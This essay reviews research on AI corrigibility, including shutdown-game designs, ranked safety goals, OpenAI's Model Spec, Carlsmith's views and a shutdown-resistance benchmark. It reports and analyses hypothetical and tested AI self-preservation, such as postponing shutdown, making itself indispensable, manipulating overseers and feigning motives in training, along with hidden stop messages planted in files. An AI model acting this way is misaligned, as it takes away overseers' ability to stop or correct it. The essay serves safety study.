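Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss is also hard to separate from the benefit, because a robot that preferred longer lives enough to charge its battery would have the same kind of reason to block its switch. A designer would need to distinguish extending a life by charging from extending it by avoiding shutdown, which can't be done from the length of the life alone.

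Hudson also objects that the design treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. When the robot considers the longer course, it works out what would be best given that it is still running. If a press has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the robot can plan for that case as carefully as for the others.

### When stopping does harm

These designs all focus on what the robot does about its switch, but the owner may also have a reason not to use it. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil shouldn't drop it the moment she presses the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking down what it had built could require it to run for days. They consider defining a safe shutdown a hard problem in its own right, and assume that the programmers have solved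 it.

Carey and Everitt address this with two requirements beyond obedience. The agent must keep the human vigilant, so that she asks for shutdown whenever stopping would be better for her, given the information she has. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves her expected utility at zero or higher.

The last condition prevents a robot from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the household robot rewires the cellar so that the pump works only while the robot is on. It still obeys its switch and tells the owner what it has done, but she never switches it off because she knows that would flood the cellar.

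Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, the agent is good for the human on average. She asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better for her, and it stops, so if she lets it go on, going on is at least as good for her as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse for her than zero.

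The proof depends on what zero stands for. Carey and Everitt call it a neutral level of utility and leave the choice open. Suppose the robot has half painted the kitchen. Switching it off now would leave the owner slightly worse off than before it began, but much better off than if it had spilled paint on the floor. The robot fails the test of caution if zero is the state of the house that morning, but passes easily if zero is a ruined floor. Somebody has to decide how good the owner's situation must be after a shutdown, because a goal of cleaning rooms doesn't specify it.

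The conditions also allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. If the cure helps her more than the manipulation harms her, she can be vigilant and still not stop the agent.

Hudson's transformation meets the demand for obedience but not the other two. The designers would have to start with a base goal that already gave the robot reasons to keep its owner informed and to make itself safe to stop.

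### The three test situations

Whether these robots fetch coffee depends on the job they were given. An order for coffee gives them a reason to go to the kitchen if their job includes carrying out the owner's orders, but not if it is only to clean rooms. The owner of Hudson's robot can correct its goal as well as switch it off, so she could also send "make coffee" through an approved channel as a change of goal. The robot would accept the change and pursue coffee as its new job. All three designs are meant to make the robot stop if she presses the button while it is on its way. If she only calls out "never mind", its response depends on its job.

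The cleaning robot cleans during the hour she is asleep, and it needs no supervision or guesswork to find something to do. With utility indifference or the basic version of Hudson's design, it works as though nothing will ever switch it off, so it doesn't spend time testing its switch or mending the frayed wire. Thornley's robot also cleans, but if its battery is running down, it may choose at random whether to charge itself.

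The humming box example shows most clearly why the job matters. A robot whose job is to carry out orders unplugs the pump and has no reason to warn the owner, while a robot whose job is to protect the house may refuse. The second robot is corrigible about being switched off but not about what it does while it is on, so the owner can still switch it off and unplug the pump herself.

Carey and Everitt's conditions would require the robot to warn her if unplugging the pump would do her more harm than switching the robot off, because she can't ask for a shutdown in time unless she knows about the water. If she understands the warning and still prefers quiet, unplugging the pump may be good for her by her own standard, and the robot is then allowed to do it. If she is making a mistake, she isn't vigilant, and the robot can't meet the conditions by obeying her.

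### What remains if the job is empty

To test whether these designs answer the emptiness objection, suppose the designers score every state of the house the same. Under utility indifference, every action the robot could take before a press then has the same value. Under Hudson's transformation, every prediction is the same and only the bonus differs, so the robot prefers accepting corrections to refusing them but has no preference about what to do while it accepts them. Thornley's robot has no preferences at all, because it never had any between courses of different lengths and now has none between courses of equal length.

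These designs therefore leave the objection to pure corrigibility unanswered, because all their guidance about ordinary actions comes from the added task. Under utility indifference, the robot doesn't even care about its switch until somebody presses it, so it is corrigible in a weaker sense than Harms's Cora, who looks for faults to report.

Harms objects that a second goal brings with it the usual reasons to resist correction. Hudson's proofs answer this objection by showing that it needn't hold for an agent that has exactly the transformed goal. It is less certain whether training can produce such an agent. Hudson argues that short-sightedness is a reasonable starting point for a neural network and that training would have to add long-term goals, but admits that nobody can be sure how networks change as they learn.

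A designer who mainly wants the coffee made may not mind the concession, but it means the job has to cover a great deal, including warnings, care of the switch and a safe way to stop. The designers will probably get some of this wrong. The owner will notice if the robot scrubs the wrong floor, and can correct it. But if the designers forgot to give it a reason to warn her, she may not find out until the cellar floods.

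## Ranking safety goals above a task

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent four separate safety goals and ranks them all above the task. Because the goals are separate, we can remove the task and calculate what the agent would do with only the safety goals.

### Five goals in strict order

The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither player sees everything and the robot can also send messages. In each round it can still act, switch itself off or ask, and a refusal switches it off for good. Five goals score the round:

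| Goal | How it scores a round | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 50 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, down to −1 if it changes | 40 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the robot says is true, otherwise −1 | 30 |
| Low impact | 0 if a list of other measures is unchanged, down to −1 if they change | 25 |
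| Task | The value of the result, here between −1 and 1 | 1 |

"Unchanged" means the same as if the robot had done nothing that round while the rest of the world carried on. For low impact, the designers list things the robot should leave alone, such as its power supply, and the robot loses points for changing them in either direction.

A ranking is strict, or lexicographic, if no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Nayebi gets this effect from an ordinary weighted sum by setting the weights far enough apart.

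The weights in the table are made up, but they meet the paper's conditions if the smallest impact the robot can have is 0.1. An impact of that size loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, and the task can make up at most 2, the difference between its best and worst results. A lie loses 2 × 30 = 60 points, and low impact and the task together can make up only 27. Acting without approval loses 100 points, and the three lowest goals together can make up only 87. The task's reward has to be bounded, because a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh all the goals ranked above it.

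Switch access has no such condition, because proposing and waiting is supposed to leave the switch unaffected. The order of the second and third goals is therefore less strict than it looks. If this robot could keep its switch working only by lying, it would tell the truth and lose the switch, because its score would drop by 40 points instead of 60.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers a single round. It assumes that the robot has exactly these scores, chooses the best option, and can always propose and wait. The robot's best policy is then to propose and wait, leave the switch working, say only true things, and have no measured impact. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, it defers no matter how poor the owner's judgement is.

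When safety goals rank above a task, the task has very little effect on what the robot does. In Nayebi's proof, the proposed action is already given, so the robot chooses only which true message to send with it. If one message has less impact than the others, the robot has to send that one regardless of the task. The proof also assumes that some true message reduces the impact to zero.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the owner approves everything. When the agent asks, she says yes and ends up worse off than if she had refused. To show that the agent benefits its owner on average, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

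A second theorem allows for mistakes in learning the scores and in planning. With the weights above, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the robot's plan falls short of the best one by at most 0.01, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has a measured impact is at most about 11 per cent. This limit is high mostly because the margin between 2.5 and 2 is narrow, and designers could widen it by giving the task less weight. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. That is much harder to check, because a robot that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a rare case.

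The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. Its proof corrects one misstep at a time and must allow for each correction changing all later scores. With these weights, the theorem applies only if the robot values a point in the next round at less than 0.2 per cent of a point now. Other weights help only a little. The first three must each exceed the fourth, so no weights work if a point in the next round is worth a ninth or more of a point now. Nayebi puts the limit as high as a third, but seems to overlook that raising the fourth weight requires raising the first three too. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

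The many-round theorem also guarantees the owner a benefit, but the guarantee is empty unless every safe round is worth at least the maximum the task allows. No round can be worth more than that, so every safe round must be perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

Nayebi also tracks gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If nothing else goes wrong, the theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that the meter ever passes a given level. For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, that limit is 96 per cent, which provides little reassurance. The true chance may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

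Helpers that the agent builds inherit its five goals, but somebody might still break in and replace those goals. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. If such a program existed, one could use it to find out whether any piece of software ever finishes running. One would build a robot that stands idle while the software runs and cuts the wire to its own off switch if the software finishes, then use the program to check whether the robot will ever misbehave. Alan Turing proved that no program can predict whether software will finish in every case.

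An agent's behaviour can be checked over a limited number of steps, and Nayebi recommends repeated audits that do this. The test in Nayebi's 2025 proof runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated chance of misbehaviour is below a quarter. A robot that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass, although the same theorem defines an agent as safe only if its chance of misbehaviour is zero.

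### Deleting the task

Suppose the household robot can fetch coffee without asking, wait without proposing anything, or ask whether to fetch coffee. The robot says nothing false, its switch keeps working, and the owner will agree to whatever it proposes. The task score is 1 if the robot fetches coffee and 0 otherwise.

With the task deleted, fetching coffee without asking scores −50 for deference and 30 for truthfulness, a total of −20. Waiting scores 30 if it is not on the deference goal's list of moves, since unlisted moves get 0 for deference. In the many-round game, doing nothing can be one of the robot's actions, and doing it without asking would then also score −50 for deference. Asking scores 50 + 30 = 80. The four safety goals therefore favour asking by a wide margin, rather than producing a tie or favouring the null action.

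But deference gives the same score for any proposal. The robot could just as well ask, "Shall I do nothing?" Adding that option changes the result, which now depends on whether coffee affects anything on the low-impact list:

| Option | Task deleted, coffee not measured | Task deleted, coffee has an impact of 0.1 | Task restored, coffee not measured | Task restored, coffee has an impact of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
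| Fetch coffee without asking | −20 | −22.5 | −19 | −21.5 |
| Wait without asking | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ask to fetch coffee | 80 | 77.5 | 81 | 78.5 |
| Ask to do nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If making coffee doesn't affect the safety goals on the list, the robot has a reason to ask for permission, but no reason to ask to make coffee rather than to do nothing. If making coffee does affect them, the robot prefers to ask for permission to do nothing. The emptiness objection is therefore wrong that the robot has no reason to ask, but nearly right that it has no reason to choose what to ask for.

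An order from the owner would not change the first two columns. Nayebi labels the first goal both deference and command-compliance, but its formula depends only on whether the robot proposes and waits, not on whether the proposal relates to the order. Harms's Cora has a reason to draw the cats because Prince asked for them, whereas this robot has a reason to do what its owner asks only if its task includes carrying out orders.

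### Keeping low impact from stopping all work

With the task restored, the robot offers coffee in the third column, where that option scores one point higher than the next best. In the fourth column it still asks to do nothing. Better coffee wouldn't change this, because the weights ensure that no task result can outweigh any measured impact. Since every job has some effect on the world, ranking low impact above the task could make the robot useless.

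This problem doesn't come up in the one-round game, because the robot can't choose to do nothing. Nayebi uses the null action in that game only as a benchmark for measuring impact. In the many-round game, doing nothing can be one of the actions, and the designers must include at least one "admissible" task action. Nayebi doesn't explain what would make fetching coffee admissible.

Whether the robot can make coffee depends mostly on the choice of measures. Nayebi suggests checking whether anybody can still switch the robot off and whether its goals are the same, and making coffee affects neither. The proofs don't depend on a particular list. However, Nayebi wants the measures to be varied so that they detect many kinds of irreversible action, and the longer the list, the more housework will affect something on it. For example, a list that included the amount of coffee in the cupboard would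 stop the robot from making coffee.

The designers could also ignore any impact below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, an impact of 0.1 counts as zero, and the robot offers coffee again. Nayebi briefly mentions this as a way to keep the weights manageable when the smallest impact is tiny. Nayebi's other method, rounding impacts up to the next step on a scale, wouldn't help, because even the slightest effect would then count as a full step. But with a threshold, each round is still compared with doing nothing in that round, so a robot could make a hundred small changes, none of which counts, and leave the house very different.

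The loss-of-control meter raises the same difficulty. A corrigible action must not raise the meter's expected level above what it would be if the robot did nothing. Designers assign each action a risk of zero or more, and doing nothing has a risk of zero. The robot may therefore fetch coffee only if they assign that action a risk of exactly zero.

Ranking safety goals above a task doesn't by itself protect ordinary work. The designers have to decide in advance which effects don't matter, and they need some idea of what people want in order to decide well.

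### Which goals belong to corrigibility?

Deference and switch access correspond to the first three requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. Deference is stricter than their requirement that an agent not resist being stopped, because this agent must also get approval before it does anything. The switch goal penalises any change, so repairing a broken switch scores as badly as breaking a working one. This keeps the robot from testing its switch all day, but it also gives the robot a reason to leave a fault alone. The design therefore falls short of Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage.

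Truthfulness is harder to place. It isn't one of the five numbered requirements, but Harms has pointed out that the 2015 paper also says an AI must not try to "manipulate or deceive its programmers". He asked whether this belongs to corrigibility, to safe exploration or to neither. Nayebi justifies truthfulness as support for the third requirement, because a truthful robot can't use false stories to get itself switched off. This justification covers lies about the switch or the robot's own faults, which affect the owner's control. The truthfulness goal is broader than corrigibility needs, because it forbids lies about whether her haircut suits her just as firmly. It is also too narrow, because a robot can satisfy it by staying silent.

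Whether low impact is part of corrigibility depends on which measures of impact are on the list. A measure of whether anybody can switch the robot off clearly belongs. A measure of the state of the garden protects something the owner may value, so it adds content beyond accepting correction. The measure of whether the robot's goals have changed may work against correction. Nayebi includes it to discourage the agent from changing its goals or getting a human to change them. But if the robot notices a mistake in its goals that the owner would correct if she knew, telling her would lead to a change that wouldn't happen otherwise. The robot therefore scores better by keeping quiet, whereas Cora would have told Prince at once.

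Without its task, the agent is therefore purely corrigible only if its designers leave much off its list of safety goals. Even then, it is better at being stopped than at being corrected.

### The three test situations

When the owner orders coffee, the full robot asks whether it should fetch some, even though she has just told it to. If she says yes, it fetches the coffee, provided that its task rewards carrying out her orders and that fetching coffee has no measured impact. If she changes her mind before it sets out, she can say no, but in this game saying no switches the robot off permanently. The reduced robot also asks her a question, but her order doesn't affect which one. It may offer coffee, offer to water the plants, or ask to stand still.

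The game assumes that she always answers, so it doesn't cover the hour when she is asleep. Both robots make a proposal and wait. If designers counted her silence as a refusal, the robot would be off by morning, and if they counted it as consent, the robot could do anything while she slept. The reduced robot has no reason to wake her, but the full robot might, because it can't tidy the kitchen without her approval.

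When she orders the robot to unplug the humming box, both versions have to ask before unplugging it, which gives her a second chance to think. But truthfulness doesn't require them to mention the water, and it may even discourage a warning. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the cellar will flood, saying so has an expected truth score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while silence scores 1. The difference lowers the robot's total by 3 points, more than the task could ever add. The robot can avoid this loss by reporting only what it has observed, such as a label on the box that reads "pump".

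Whether a robot has a reason to report the label depends on its other goals. If a dry cellar is on the low-impact list, both robots do best either to mention the label, which makes the owner less likely to approve the plan, or to propose leaving the box alone. If the cellar isn't on the list, the reduced robot is indifferent between telling her and keeping quiet. The full robot then follows its task. It tells her if the task is to protect the house, but keeps quiet if the task is to get her orders carried out, because she might withdraw this order.

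## Instructions and values in deployed AI models

Nayebi gives each of an agent's goals an exact weight. Companies that sell AI models can't set a model's goals so precisely. They describe in ordinary language how the model should behave, then train it to behave that way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its description as the Model Spec. One recent version comes close to the idea behind pure corrigibility, because it allows the model only goals that follow from its instructions.

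### OpenAI's rule against other goals

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule headed "No other objectives". The model may pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions" and by the Spec itself. It must not try to earn money for OpenAI, keep itself running, avoid shutdown, collect computing power or data, or enforce the law or morality. It may consider these things only as a means of following instructions. Under this rule, the household robot could charge its battery to finish the washing-up, but not just to stay on.

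OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. Its rules come first, then those of developers, who build products with the models, and then those of users. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Text in files, on web pages or in the output of other programs has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. Most of the top-ranked rules forbid things, such as helping to build weapons. If two top-ranked rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

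The ban on weapons is added content for a user, who can't cancel it, but more like a standing order for OpenAI, which can rewrite it. The model should follow only the version of the Spec it was trained on, so nobody can loosen its rules by claiming that a newer version permits more.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would settle moral questions for all their users. It already settles some by banning certain requests, but a short list of bans leaves users more freedom than a model that judged the social value of every request would.

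Publishing the rule doesn't ensure that a model has no other goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match the Spec and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model that had learned to seek users' approval might pass many of the same tests as one that only followed instructions.

### When instructions run out

Sometimes a user pastes an error message into a chat and adds nothing. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to work out what she wants, which is probably an explanation. If the model can't tell, it should make a safe guess or ask her. When it is acting on her behalf and doesn't know what she values, it should be especially careful to avoid mistakes that nobody can undo.

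To guess well, the model needs some idea of what people want. It should assume that a user's preferences are like those of an average, reasonable person, and that she has a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. Her instructions override these assumptions. The assumptions resemble Q in Harms's withdrawn formula because designers choose them in advance and they guide the model until the principal has made her wishes clear.

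OpenAI also limits how much the model may do unasked. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. Before a long job, the user and the model agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. The agreement includes a timer, and when it runs out, the model stops until the user confirms a new agreement. The model must not go beyond the agreement, even if that would be good for the user.

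The emptiness objection is therefore weak while the model is working, because the model has a task and can guess the details. Once the timer runs out, it has no reason to continue, but OpenAI intends it to stop then. A purely corrigible agent like Harms's Cora would instead keep looking for faults to report.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision also adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, Infobae reports in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

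*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article in Clubic, describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking. ChatGPT uses what it knows about his longer-term wishes to decide when to ask, but he still decides what to order.

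In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means necessary. The model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. Honesty rules out inventing a death in the family, despite the user's instruction, so the model has to tell him it failed and ask whether he will pay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. CNA, in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, compares the revision to rival Anthropic's approach of guiding its models with a written "constitution" of principles.

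Written values can help a model understand what its principal wants, as in the fondant example, or they can be things the model cares about regardless of what its principal wants. Harms's objection applies to the second kind of value.

### What a model could fall back on

A model that cares only about obedience has no other reason to avoid harm if its obedience fails or somebody misdirects it. Suppose a burglar convinces a household robot that he is the owner's brother and has come to collect her television. The robot has a reason to check his story, because its goal is to obey the owner, not him. But once he has fooled it, it has no other reason to refuse, so it carries the television to his van. If it also cared about the people in the house, it might refuse an order to lock one of them in the cellar, whoever it thought was giving the order.

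The robot could also stop obeying because it no longer cares about obedience. By the logic of the emptiness objection, a robot left with no goals would have no reason to harm anyone. But faulty training is more likely to leave a model with an unintended goal than with none. If the model also cared about people, that might limit the damage, unless the same training had distorted that concern too.

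Harms would rather do without this protection because he thinks any second goal can become a reason to resist correction. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and cares 1 per cent about paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would serve its paperclip goal very well and its corrigibility very badly, and when asked which goal would prevail, Harms said that you don't know.

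A fallback meant only for emergencies doesn't avoid the problem, because the robot has to recognise an emergency. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it receives 1,000 orders a year, 10 of them from burglars posing as the owner. Its concern for the household makes it refuse 8 of those 10, but it also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the owner's 990 orders, or about 10. Stopping the burglars is worth those mistakes if the owner was asking for coffee, but not if she was trying to switch off a dangerous robot.

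The designers could let the robot refuse orders to do things but never orders to stop. A burglar could then order it to switch off, but he couldn't make it carry the television. The fallback would also give the robot no reason to resist shutdown, as long as it applied only to what the robot was about to do and the robot had no wish to stay on and protect people. But the owner might want to retrain the robot because it keeps refusing reasonable orders, and the robot would have a reason to oppose the retraining if it cared about what happened to the household afterwards.

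### Refusing to go rogue

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, takes a view between these two. He grants that it would be disastrous for an AI to pursue slightly wrong long-term goals to the limit. But he thinks an AI can follow instructions safely without having long-term goals that we would be happy to see pursued that far. He would mostly prefer it to have no long-term goals except those that follow from its instructions.

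He cares most about whether the AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, which include resisting shutdown, resisting changes to its values and taking over the world. He wants the AI's motive for rejecting them to apply to its own actions rather than to distant outcomes, like a person who refuses to steal rather than one who calculates how to minimise theft. The motive can be strange by human standards, provided the AI behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misclassify some pictures that a person wouldn't.

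The difference between actions and outcomes matters to Harms's objection. Suppose one robot refuses to lock its owner out of its controls, and another wants as few lockouts as possible. The owner is about to install faulty software that would cause ten lockouts. The second robot has a reason to lock her out for the afternoon to prevent them. The first robot won't lock her out, even to preserve its own reluctance to do so, so a second motive needn't become a reason to resist correction.

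The robot's reluctance to seize control is a constraint, so it doesn't tell the robot whether to make coffee. In Carlsmith's plan, people's instructions do that. The constraint is a limited fallback. If the robot stopped caring about instructions, it would still refuse to seize control, but it might let the cellar flood.

Carlsmith says that whether an AI goes rogue also depends on how satisfied it is with its best safe option, how much it wants the power it could gain, and how much it fears failing. Harms tries to remove the AI's desire for power by giving it no goals that power would serve. Carlsmith relies more on the AI's aversion to rogue behaviour, so he can tolerate some unwanted desires if the aversion is strong enough.

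He accepts that an AI with long-term goals may look for a way around whatever it refuses to do. A robot that won't jam its switch might hide its owner's glasses so that she can't find the switch. Such an AI might also pretend to have the right motives during training, or apply them badly in an unfamiliar situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than we are and have strange motives, and he wants people to stop quickly if they ever have to do it.

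Carlsmith notes that when current AIs seek power in tests, they mostly do so for understandable reasons, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He also thinks that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should count good behaviour as evidence too. AIs have behaved both well and badly in shutdown tests.

### Does an unfinished task make models resist shutdown?

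In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, turned records of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut each record off partway through, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains developers' conversations with coding agents.

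The message had six versions. One only asked the agent to stop, and the others mentioned an overseer's order, an emergency, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the message's digital signature. The researchers ran 63,000 tests across seven models and ten positions in each record. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue working.

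Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature check, and hid one of the stop messages in files and data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. A model should ignore a hidden message, so stopping was the mistake there. The Terminal-Bench results were:

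| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Hidden messages that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

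Some models clearly gave the task as their reason for continuing. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine, then postponed it because a finished repair was still "unsubmitted". On Terminal-Bench, models put the task first in 22 per cent of non-compliant responses and said that it was nearly finished in another 5.4 per cent. Together, these two reasons account for about 1 per cent of all Terminal-Bench tests, 0.5 per cent of SWE-chat tests and 0.2 per cent of SWE-bench tests.

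These figures are rough. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and the task may have influenced some of those. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. If unfinished work was the cause, models should have resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. They resisted that message least in all three collections when they could check signatures, but without the check they complied most readily with the overseer's order.

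### Confusion about who is in charge

Another explanation is that models misjudge which instruction has priority. This would fit the Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, in which resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. A model that continues after a shutdown message might be following its original instructions because it doesn't recognise that the new one has more authority.

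Across the two benchmarks, non-compliance averaged about 12 per cent without the signature check and about 2 per cent with it. Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 23 per cent to zero on the same tasks. Along with the signatures, the researchers told models who the trusted operator was and reminded them that they could check the message. The comparison shows that these measures helped overall, but not which one helped most.

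Hidden messages give models reason to be suspicious. In the tests without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones, while Qwen ignored all the hidden ones and nearly half of the genuine ones. Each model received only 32 hidden messages, so the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern suggests that a model can appear corrigible partly because it obeys anybody. A reliable way to recognise its principal would do more to fix this than kinder values would.

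Even with the check, suspicion was the most common reason models gave for not stopping on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses. Most of the suspicious responses came from Qwen, and few used the check. When a fallback depends on the model's judgement of who is in charge, a model that doubts a genuine order can resist the right person.

Sometimes a model misread the message itself. Kimi, for example, was told that 95 per cent of the budget was gone and that it must stop immediately. It treated this order as a deadline and replied that it needed to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out.

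Confusion about authority doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, though. On SWE-chat, the request arrived as the user's next message, and 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those responses make up less than 1 per cent of the SWE-chat tests. Even that figure probably overstates the resistance, because in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action.

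Biyani and colleagues tested only what happens once a shutdown request arrives, so, as they point out, an agent that manipulated people into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The tests also covered only software work and only tasks given in the models' instructions, so they don't show what a model would do for a goal it acquired in training.

This last limit matters for the dispute about values. Every model in these tests was ordered to finish a job and then ordered to stop. An agent that cared only about obedience could also fail to stop if it gave the first order too much weight, and Herd's ranked list of instructions is meant to solve this problem. So the tests are evidence that unfinished orders sometimes compete with shutdown, but not much evidence about whether kindness or honesty would.

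### Training a model only to be corrigible

Testing Harms's claim would require training a model for corrigibility alone and comparing it with one that has other values. When he recorded the interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he knew of essentially no experiments on his proposal, no benchmarks for it and nobody working on corrigibility full-time. Hudson's later experiments, described above, trained small agents to pursue a task in a corrigible way, so corrigibility was not their only goal.

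Researchers could usefully compare two copies of one model, training the first only to keep its principal in control and the second to do this and also care about people's welfare. They could then test how both respond to genuine shutdown requests, attempts to change their values, and harmful orders from impostors. The results could support both Harms, who would expect the second model to resist correction more often, and defenders of a fallback, who would expect it to do less harm when an impostor deceived it.

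The shutdown part of the comparison would need many tests, because current models rarely resist shutdown. If one copy failed to comply in 1 per cent of tests and the other in 0.5 per cent, researchers would need about 4,700 independent tests of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. ShutdownMod used 9,000 for each model, but many shared a task and so weren't independent.

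Such an experiment could also test the emptiness objection. Researchers could leave the first model without orders for an hour and see whether it reported faults and prepared for corrections, as Cora would, or did nothing useful. If it tidied its records, they would still have to find out whether it did so because it valued its principal's control or because training had taught it to like tidy records.

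### The three test situations

If the household robot's manufacturer adopted OpenAI's rules of October 2025, the robot would fetch coffee when its owner ordered it, because she had asked and no higher-ranking rule forbade it. If she cancelled the order while the robot was on its way, it would stop, because the later instruction replaces the earlier one. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that a real model might occasionally finish making the coffee before stopping.

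While its user is asleep, a robot whose only goal is to accept correction completes any job she has already agreed to, stays within the agreed limits and stops when the timer runs out. It doesn't tidy the kitchen just because it thinks she would like that. A robot that cared about her comfort for its own sake might tidy it, but might also take the battery out of her alarm clock so she could sleep longer.

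OpenAI tells a model to ask first in cases like the humming box, where the owner may have made a mistake and the damage would be hard to undo. The robot explains that the box is a pump and unplugs it if she still insists, since it may disagree politely but should respect her decision. The rules are less clear if the water would also ruin a neighbour's cellar. The robot should keep harm to other people low, and the manufacturer may have given preventing some kinds of harm priority over her orders. Carlsmith's constraint wouldn't settle this either, because leaving the pump running against her wishes is disobedient but hardly an attempt to take control.
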